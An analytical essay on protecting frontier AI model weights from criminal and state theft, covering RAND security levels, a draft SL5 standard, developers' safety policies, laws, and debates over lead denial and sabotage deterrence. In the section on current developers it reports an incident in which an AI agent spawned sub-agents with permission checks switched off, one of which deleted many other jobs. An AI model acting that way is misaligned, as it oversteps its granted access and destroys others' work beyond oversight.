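Staff are harder to check. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. People in the most sensitive jobs fill in a questionnaire modelled on the one for US security clearances, are interviewed, and repeat the screening every 13 months. But a company can use only records that private employers may lawfully see, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a top intelligence service. Even government vetting missed Ana Montes, who was already working for Cuba when she joined the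 US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985 and spied there for 16 years. The draft also requires two authorized people to be present in protected areas at all times, which helps even when vetting has missed a spy.

### What has changed since 2024

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need government help, partly because the necessary technology was missing. It thought off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that serving a model to customers at SL5 needed more research.

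The main advance since then is a detailed plan. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wrote the draft standard with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The web edition of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has 43 controls in ten families, such as access control and personnel security. It covers only the controls that take years to prepare, and a developer would need many others.

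Secure chips take years because manufacturers have to build in the security features before they send a design to the factory. A developer that asks for them when it places an order is too late. Secure buildings are also slow, because a protected room needs an unbroken barrier of walls, floor and ceiling, with every pipe and cable opening secured, and a company cannot quickly add that to a data centre full of running machines.

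The Task Force wants developers to prepare all this early so they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Six months is most of the average American lead over China. A developer that waited to start the switch until it had a model worth protecting would leave the model exposed for most of the time in which a theft could erase the lead.

The draft is mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research, whose best model is worth more used internally than sold. The protected network it describes has no outside connection. This suits an unreleased research model, where weight security does the most to protect a lead, but it does not solve RAND's problem of serving customers at SL5.

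Links between sites are another unsolved problem. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even several encryption devices in a row can protect a long-distance connection from a state, and they currently forbid direct network connections between enclaves. Staff would have to move large amounts of data on encrypted drives instead, and training one model across several data centres might become impractical. NIST, the US standards agency, also warned in a draft on AI data centres that attackers can intercept traffic between sites that train a model together, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

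Ordinary data centre standards do not fill these gaps. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that they rarely require enough protection against stray signals outside classified sites, and that monitoring methods designed for office networks may not handle the volume of data in AI training. RAND called for two kinds of hardware, confidential computing and a tamper-proof module for weights. Two years later, experts in *AI Security Priorities* still ranked work on both among the field's ten most important tasks.

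### Where developers are now

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, 2026). Mehta adds that their safeguards may still work against criminals (*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

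Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without internal access. The objection matters when judging whether a company is just above or just below SL3, because outsiders cannot see many of the relevant measures, such as who can use the weights and how closely the company watches them. It matters much less to the claim about China, because Anthropic had already said something similar.

In August, Anthropic published a 186-page report on its models' risks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, the company again excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days from the scope of its ASL-3 security, and said that no frontier developer, itself included, met the bar for stopping them. Anthropic is a credible source on its own weaknesses, but it knows less about its competitors' defences and has an interest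 in not looking worse than they do.

The August report lists ten controls on the weights. At least two of them, limiting outgoing data and allowing only approved programs to run, resemble measures that RAND first asks for at SL4. So a company can have parts of SL4 and still miss SL3. Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version, so outsiders cannot tell how complete those controls are.

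One incident in the report suggests a gap in monitoring. An employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents, but its after-the-fact monitoring still does not cover all staff and all uses of sensitive clusters. The resources may not have included weights, but a thief who caused no damage on that cluster might have gone unnoticed.

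Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect because it is adding computing power from several providers whose security varies, and because attackers' skills are improving faster than defences. Its efforts against distillation and false accounts also make theft more attractive by making other ways of copying a model more difficult.

Anthropic's published roadmap of safety goals shows how far the company is from isolation. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had not focused on providing equally strong physical protection. It aims to complete most of a list of major security improvements by July 2027. But it thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as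 soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, the models that most need SL5 will arrive a year or two before the Task Force's target.

### What further progress would cost

The best-known estimate of the cost of full-scale SL5 data centres is tens of billions of dollars. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, gives it in a proposal for a national programme, published by IFP, an American think tank. Under the proposal, the government would own the data centres, companies would help run them, and the White House would coordinate the wider programme over two to three years. Before building at full scale, the government would study feasibility and test small sites that run models but do not train them.

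That figure is for whole data centres, which cost billions of dollars even with ordinary security, so it does not show how much of that money is for protection against states. The two to three years cover the coordination, not construction, so they are not an estimate of how soon a site could open.

According to the proposal, companies will not pay for this by themselves because each bears only part of the harm if someone compromises its model, and one that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. Rosen wants the government to give companies classified threat assessments and specialist help, which they could not buy.

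Developers may care more about losing research speed than about money. Mehta reports Rosen's view that SL5-style measures such as isolation, supply-chain controls and tighter access could slow model improvement. Anthropic built its prototypes largely to find out how much such measures would reduce productivity, but it has published no figure. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures they expected to be costly. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this was neither necessary nor feasible.

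The earlier illustrations suggest how large a slowdown might be acceptable. In those illustrations, once AI did most of the research, a theft gained the rival about six months over the first year, and state-level security cut the chance of theft by 50 percentage points. Security would then preserve about three months of lead on average, so a developer would come out ahead if the measures slowed its research by less than a quarter over that year. If people still did most of the research, the theft would gain the rival less, and a smaller slowdown would cancel the benefit.

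### Is SL4 worth having against a state?

Even if SL5 is years away, SL4 would force a state to use an OC5 operation to steal the weights, where one of its many OC4 operations might otherwise have been enough. OC5 operations are scarce even for the most capable states, which also want them for military and diplomatic targets. But if the most pessimistic of RAND's experts are right, SL4 would not stop a state that gave the theft top priority.

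This works only if SL4 also holds against repeated attempts. If each OC4 operation had a 5 percent chance of success, a state that made ten independent attempts would have about a 40 percent chance of getting the weights. A developer at SL4 would therefore have to find out how failed attacks worked and close the gaps, so that later attempts were less likely to succeed.

SL4 can also delay a theft, which helps more with denying rival states a lead than with preventing misuse. If a rival would match a model in seven months anyway, a four-month delay cuts the time the theft saves from seven months to three. But if criminals would find the same model useful for five years, a four-month delay does little to reduce the danger.

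The limit on outgoing data also gives the developer a chance to notice a theft. If copying the whole file would take two years, as described earlier, a developer that discovered the leak after three months would have lost an eighth of the file, which is of little use without the rest. A thief who could not wait would have to try something more conspicuous, such as getting a drive past guards who search for devices. Even if the developer discovered the theft too late to stop it, governments would have some warning and could prepare defences and respond to the thief.

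SL4 is less useful if a developer adopts only the measures it finds convenient. RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. If a developer isolates its servers but barely vets the administrators who run them, an intelligence service can recruit an administrator instead of attacking the network.

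## Is denying rival states a lead a goal worth pursuing?

Hardly anybody thinks terrorists should have a model that could help them kill thousands of people. Denying rival states a lead is more controversial, because it helps one country at another's expense. Even people who want strong security disagree about whether keeping a rival behind makes the world safer.

### The case for a protected lead

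The best-known case for this goal is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The case centers on superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Aschenbrenner expects developers to reach it through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better one in less time.

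In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner admits that stealing GPT-4's weights would not have done much for China. He most fears a theft just before an intelligence explosion. A rival that stole an automated researcher then could start its own explosion, even from far behind, and the United States would lose its lead. If security were not ready by then, the United States would have to either continue with weights that China could steal or pause and perhaps lose its lead.

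Such a theft could shorten the leader's advantage by months, but "vanish" is too strong if the rival has few chips, because it would soon start falling behind again. Aschenbrenner also expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, whereas Epoch AI has measured an average lead of seven months. Leaked secrets may explain part of the difference, but nobody has shown how much.

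Another argument is that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a later essay in the series, Aschenbrenner writes that a leader could "cash in" part of its lead, for example by pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its systems are under control. A country seven months ahead could do that and still be a month ahead. If its rival had just stolen its best model and could improve it at full speed, the same pause would put the leader six months behind.

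Anthropic's *2028* (2026) similarly argues that if Chinese companies are close behind, American ones will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping distillation. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, but the pressure it describes is real.

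A lead over China makes slowing down possible, but someone still has to choose to do it. The lead belongs to the United States as a whole, while each company decides how fast to work. Anthropic could not safely use a seven-month lead over China for a six-month pause if OpenAI were only a few weeks behind Anthropic. The government would probably have to make all the leading companies pause together.

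Supporters also argue that a leading state will agree to limits on AI development only if rivals cannot catch up by stealing its models. Suppose the United States and China agreed to stop training stronger models, and inspectors could monitor every large training run. China could still catch up by stealing an American model, since copying one requires no training run. American leaders would have good reason to refuse such a deal until they trusted the security of American models.

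Aschenbrenner doubts that any agreement would hold in a close race. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would not have changed the balance much. If both had been close to zero, a small secret programme could have given one of them a huge advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI agreement would be similarly fragile if a few months' lead were decisive. He would therefore wait until it was clear that the United States would win, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits if it accepted safety rules. Anthropic also thinks safety talks go best from a large lead.

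The early history of nuclear weapons gives little support to the idea that a rival will accept terms because it is behind. In 1946, when it alone had the bomb, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later, using a design that spies had taken from Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first bombs. The two countries did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. This history gives more support to guarding secrets.

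### The case against

Aschenbrenner's own essays give a rival good reason to fear an American lead. He thinks a couple of years' lead in superintelligence would let the United States destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could use them. He also wants a lead of about the same size for safety. Chinese leaders could not be sure which use the United States intended, and a later American president might change it.

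*Please Don't Win the AI Race* compares such a lead to an American device that could shoot down every Soviet nuclear missile. The Soviet Union would have had to act before the Americans finished building it. Aschenbrenner accepts that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous", at least initially. A lead long enough for a leisurely pause could therefore also provoke a war.

Security could also encourage racing. If a rival can steal every new model within weeks, a developer gains less from being first. Once the weights are secure, each month of faster research gives the developer an advantage that others can't copy. Whether the leading state would use that advantage to improve safety or to get further ahead depends on its government and companies.

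Other objections concern the secrecy that state-proof security may require. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) cites Los Alamos, which demanded total secrecy and centralized control, as a precedent. Even Vice President Harry Truman did not learn the details of the atomic bomb project until he became president in April 1945. With a similarly closed project to build superintelligence, very few people could object if its leaders missed a danger or used the system to take power.

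*Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that state-proof security would also slow safety research a lot, which would offset some of the extra time the lead was supposed to provide. If the research slowed by a quarter, for example, a six-month pause would produce only four and a half months' worth of safety research.

Some supporters of denying rival states a lead also worry about too much secrecy. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about unreleased American models than American leaders do. It argues that the government should study these models with their developers as well as help protect them.

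A developer can avoid part of this problem because it can keep model weights secret without keeping the whole project secret. For example, it can let outsiders test a model on the developer's servers and publish what they find. Algorithmic insights are harder to keep secret while allowing scrutiny, because a developer that explains how it trained a model may reveal the method.

### Deterrence by sabotage

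*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats rogue actors and great powers as separate problems. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists through nonproliferation, the part of the strategy that Toner criticized. For great powers, they propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

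MAIM assumes that any great power would try to stop a rival from building AI that could dominate it. It would first threaten sabotage and, if the rival carried on, covertly interfere with training. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks and eventually to physical attacks on data centres. If both sides can do this, neither can expect to complete a bid for dominance, so neither should start one.

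The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. The main difference is that MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, the clearest trigger for stopping a project is a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human researchers.

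MAIM works only if each side can see roughly what the other is doing and can disrupt it without going to war. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want inspections and checks on chip locations, and advise states not to protect their projects against sabotage in ways that look like a drastic escalation. This is a problem for SL5, because a network with no outside connection and a closely vetted staff would keep out saboteurs and informants as well as thieves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

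Weights that a state can steal may later reach terrorists, so the nonproliferation part of the strategy is a reason to secure them against theft even by states. The deterrence part, however, is a reason to leave projects somewhat exposed.

Some measures ease this conflict. A hardware limit on outgoing data would stop much more theft than sabotage, since a saboteur may only need to get a small program in. Governments can also keep a design secret while showing how much they have built. The 1972 missile agreement forbade interference with the satellites each side used to count the other's launchers, but it did not require either side to share warhead designs.

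Those satellites had already shown how misleading secrecy could be. In the late 1950s, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had helped analysts cut their estimate of the actual number to between 10 and 25. AI is harder to monitor from space, because a data centre serving customers looks much like one running automated research. Inspectors would need a way to check what the chips were doing without seeing the weights.

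### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Critics doubt that states could agree on what would justify an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since a nuclear attack is unmistakable. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), AI takes over research gradually, so a country could keep advancing in steps each too small to justify an attack. MIRI also finds the case for inspections circular, because a state would have to threaten sabotage to get inspections but would need those inspections to know when to threaten it.

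Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has used a cyberattack to shut down the US power grid. The absence of such an attack is weak evidence that a vague threat deters, because rivals may have had other reasons to hold back. A national blackout is also easier to recognize than how much of a foreign company's research is automated.

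Speed is another problem. David Abecassis, a critic to whom Hendrycks and Khoja reply, thinks automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years, and that states could use inspections to set earlier red lines if necessary. MIRI also wants earlier red lines, but would set them much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the building of large data centres, which would also stop much useful AI development.

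The most damaging criticism is that sabotage may only cause delay. A developer can restart training from a saved copy, and MIRI estimates that Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both continued at a slower pace. Iskander Rehman and colleagues add that a state told to halt its programme has little to lose by continuing, since halting would leave it about as badly off as being sabotaged.

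Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a rival continues its project. The rival has to divert money from research to protection, and may avoid the most threatening methods. They argue that if it hardens its project and refuses to negotiate, other states can be confident that it is hostile. But a country might harden its data centres to keep weights from terrorists, or to protect a lead it plans to use for safety work, and its rivals could easily mistake that for a bid for dominance.

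MAIM's defenders also say that critics blame it for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. That is fair for poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs, which would frighten governments with or without MAIM. But a policy of sabotage gives a frightened government a way to act on its fears, and it may do so on bad information.

Lead denial is therefore easiest to justify when a country protects the weights and the most valuable methods but lets rivals see how large the project is and what rules it follows. This would still deny a rival the sudden gain from a theft, and the rival would have less reason to assume the worst. The case for lead denial is much weaker when the project is hidden and its leaders expect to dominate everyone else.

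### How other capitals describe denial

Chinese leaders usually present denial as an attempt to hold other countries back. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that stop them. In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organization for AI cooperation.

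These statements mainly concern access to chips, knowledge and markets, and do not defend the theft of weights. They suit a country that is behind at the frontier and short of chips. China has denied the American allegations about distillation and called the method common practice. So the two governments disagree about what counts as fair learning from a competitor, though neither openly claims a right to steal.

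Countries allied to neither side also tend to talk about access. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and said that governing AI included making it available to everyone, especially in poorer countries. In July 2025, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the BRICS group of large developing countries that AI must not become a privilege of a few nations. A country can want wider access to AI and still want developers to protect model weights from theft.

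Allies of the United States have also begun to worry about losing access to American models. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access and run models on machines they control. If those models were closed American ones, each such arrangement would put another copy of the weights abroad. Guaranteed access to models on the developer's own servers would avoid this.

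### An interest that rivals share

Keeping US weights from China benefits the United States at China's expense, but keeping them from a group that wants to start a pandemic benefits both countries, since the disease could reach either. Threats are also unlikely to deter such a group. China's 2023 initiative calls for joint efforts to prevent terrorists and organized criminals from misusing AI.

Rival states have cooperated on this kind of problem before. In 2004 the UN Security Council, including the United States, Russia and China, voted unanimously to require all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. From 1991, the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union, partly because it feared that someone might steal or sell them. The United States could benefit from better security at Russian warehouses without trusting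 Russia with its own secrets.

American and Chinese experts could share basic advice on protecting weights in the same way. SL3 does not aim to stop intelligence services, so helping a rival's companies reach it would do little to hinder a country's own spies. Governments would be much less willing to share SL4 or SL5 methods, which could keep those spies out. This limits what cooperation can achieve, because a state could still steal weights protected only to SL3 and pass them on.

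Open-weight releases are a bigger obstacle. Security at Chinese companies would do little to stop terrorists if those companies then published equally dangerous models. An agreement to prevent misuse by terrorists and criminals would therefore have to cover publication, and China might see American demands to limit it as another attempt to hold China back.

### What the 2026 talks agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements on the Washington agreements that the White House and China's State Council published on 25 and 26 September. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due no later than November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state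 news agency Xinhua, reported the same two points.

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. The Chinese statement still called it AI.

Neither Trump nor Xi accepted a binding limit on AI at their summit. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes US trade representative Jamieson Greer as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI unchanged, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

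The November results are less clear. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" on 19 November, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted people involved in all military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work.

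| Point | How it became public | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments published it in September | Whether it will lead to any limits |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments published it in September | What counts as an incident |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Press reports of the November summit | What the guardrails are |
| People involved in military decisions | Bessent said it on television in November | How either side would apply or check it |

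None of these points commits either country to stop stealing weights or distilling models, or to keep dangerous models from terrorists. The two countries also kept competing around the time of the talks. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its limits on exports of AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition.

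The incident channel could still help against non-state misuse. If one government learned that a criminal group had a dangerous model, it could use the channel to warn the other government before the group acted. But if the group had got the weights from the first government's own spies, that government would face an awkward choice, because a useful warning might reveal that it had stolen them.

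## Which goal do developers' policies and the law adopt?

Most developers' policies and safety laws mainly aim to prevent misuse by non-state actors. Developers pay more attention to hostile states once a model could automate AI research, but they tend to recommend security against state attackers for the whole industry without committing to it themselves. Export controls are the main means of denying rival states a lead, but they restrict what companies send abroad and do little to stop spies.

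A typical policy lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organization that evaluates AI models, counts twelve developers with such a policy. The table compares six such policies: version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the policies that Microsoft, xAI and Meta published in 2025.

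| Developer and type of model | Whom it aims to stop | Harm it has in mind | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: helps beginners make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams | Catastrophic damage | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Anthropic: helps design new ones | Teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | An event as bad as COVID-19 or worse | Roughly SL4 |
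| Anthropic: automates research | Anyone, including teams backed by top-tier states | Catastrophe | Roughly SL4 |
| Google: helps with weapons, hacking or manipulation | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | Severe, large-scale harm | SL2 with additions ("2+") |
| Google: speeds up AI research | Anyone who could use it to build stronger models | Society struggles to adapt to AI and govern it | SL3 |
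| Google: automates AI research | Anyone with enough computing power | AI that improves too fast to defend against | SL4 |
| OpenAI: frontier models | Intruders who come through networks, devices or staff | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident | Encryption, monitoring and approval by several people |
| Microsoft: high-risk models | Most cybercrime groups, and insiders | Weapons, hacking and loss of control | Restricted access and simulated attacks |
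| xAI: Grok models | A motivated non-state actor | Weapons of mass destruction and hacking | Enough to stop that actor |
| Meta: high-risk models | Hackers in general | Chemical, biological and cyber attacks | Access for a core research team only |

xAI comes closest to stating the common view outright. Microsoft goes further for models that pose a critical risk, where it expects to need physical limits on outgoing data, a measure RAND reserves for SL4. But Microsoft also says that security practices need more work before they can protect such models.

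### Anthropic's levels

"Opportunistic theft" is closer to RAND's description of SL2 than of SL3. For known weapons, Anthropic itself plans to do more than prevent opportunistic theft by keeping its ASL-3 protections, which cover most criminals and terrorists. For more dangerous models, it promises less than it recommends to the industry. It recommends roughly SL4 for models that could help design new weapons, but commits itself only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research, it promises to pursue ambitious projects on security against the best-resourced attackers and to log all critical AI development, but it doesn't commit to a particular security level.

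SL4 is too weak for the threat Anthropic describes for automated research. Anthropic wants a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by top-tier states, could use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. A state would probably give top priority to stealing a model that could do AI research for it, and stopping that would take SL5.

An exemption in the policy may explain the lower level. Developers would have to defend their weights only against the strongest attackers outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime, not against other members. No such regime exists, but if the United States and China both joined one, the strongest attacker left might be a state such as North Korea. Its attacks are more likely to be OC4, so SL4 would be about right.

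The exemption also suggests that this rule is not meant to deny rival states a lead. Under it, Anthropic could stop treating a Chinese company as a threat if the company followed the same safety rules. But that company would still close the gap if it stole an American model. Anthropic makes its case for a lead over China elsewhere, in *2028*.

A regime might bind companies but leave out their governments' intelligence services, which are the most likely thieves. A service could then steal a model from another member and lose it to criminals. The exemption would be safer if members had to apply the same standard of protection to any weights they held, and if their governments promised not to steal them.

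In May 2025, Anthropic excluded employees with access to the weights from the threats that ASL-3 must protect against. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that harm from known weapons would come from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to lead to such use. But a few thieves could still lead to many users, because one employee who published the weights could give them to everybody.

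The policy has no threshold for hacking, although hacking is probably the main reason a criminal gang would want a stolen model. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, does include offensive cyber operations among the four catastrophic risks that the law should cover.

The threshold for automated research may also come too late. Anthropic will consider it met if models could replace all its researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if better chips and methods normally increase the effective computing power behind a model 9-fold in a year, they would increase it 81-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress does not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI. A rival could still gain a lot by stealing a model that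 did much of the research behind that progress. Anthropic accepts that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may make sense.

### From commitments to recommendations

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy presented its stronger safeguards as commitments. It implied that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place, though a footnote let the company lower its standards if a competitor was passing the same threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the implied promise to pause and made SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry.

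Anthropic's reason is that the overall risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, accept that this problem is real but worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a company can publish a report admitting high risk and release the model anyway. Other developers may also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They add that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic published a proposal for legislation about three months later.

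Supporters of Anthropic's revised policy think that, on balance, an honest policy is better than a promise nobody will keep. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. Supporters point out that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

How far Anthropic's argument applies to weight security depends on whether other developers have equally dangerous models. Suppose three developers do, and each model has an independent 20 percent chance of being stolen. The chance that a thief gets at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. If one developer cuts its own risk to 2 percent, that chance falls only to 37 percent. If all three do so, it falls to 6 percent. But if only one developer's model has a particular dangerous ability, the risk of a thief getting that ability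 depends entirely on that developer's security. Anthropic's argument is therefore weakest for a leading developer's best unreleased model, which a rival state would most want.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate research. The first is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The second is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then wait until it can make that case itself or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If a rival stole the model, Anthropic could therefore lose both its lead and this second obligation to wait.

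### Google's reasons

Google recommended only SL2 for dangerous misuse until April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, the new 2+ level strengthens protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google's examples of measures include a dedicated team for insider risks, background checks, simulated attacks and round-the-clock incident response. Version 3.1 seems to be the latest, since *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) described its new levels in September.

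For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from a model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to match an OC3 group's ability to steal it. This is the common view with an even lower estimate of the attacker's ability. Google DeepMind assumes that whoever steals the weights will also use them, so it leaves out the possibility that a thief passes them on. But it also warns that a leak could be highly damaging because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build.

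Google accepts that a well-resourced state might want to steal a model that is good at hacking. But it thinks higher security is probably not worth slowing innovation for, because automated cyber-defence and social adaptation could limit the damage. This argument is stronger for hacking than for biology, but it depends on defenders detecting a theft and responding quickly. Google makes a similar argument about manipulation, citing slower harm and social defences.

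Google recommends more security for models that can speed up or automate AI research, because a thief could use a stolen one to build stronger models. For a model that only speeds up research, it recommends just SL3, since it expects much of the speed to come from the systems and working methods around the model. A thief would need those too, but might be able to steal them as well. For a model that fully automates research, Google accepts the substantial costs of SL4 but says the whole field must adopt it. Neither level seemed to apply by October 2026, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research.

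These levels are recommendations. Google may accept weaker security if that matches what other developers use for similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. If every developer used the first exception, each could justify weak security by citing the others.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, sets two capability thresholds. Models that reach the High threshold need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach the Critical threshold also need them during development. The second rule suits weight security, since a thief may be most interested in an unreleased model. But the 2025 version did not specify the safeguards for Critical models, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

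That gap became important in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first Critical model for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI had already begun changing the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing needs. OpenAI is evidently willing to devote a lot of computing power to safeguards, but monitoring on its own servers would not restrain a stolen copy.

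### Safety laws

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show compliance. A developer that signs must define a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors". A leading American developer should surely expect attacks from states, but the Code leaves that judgement to the developer.

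An early version of a METR sample policy, probably based on a draft of the Code, set SL3 as the minimum. The final Code lets each company set its own security goal, and the attackers the Code explicitly lists are close to SL3's. A company must protect a model until it publishes or securely deletes the weights, which sensibly covers retired models. The Code also exempts a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This could be a mistake if the open-weight model is better overall but worse in a dangerous area, such as biology.

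California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", which could mean anyone from an angry employee to a foreign intelligence service. The law addresses catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. It does not require a particular level of security.

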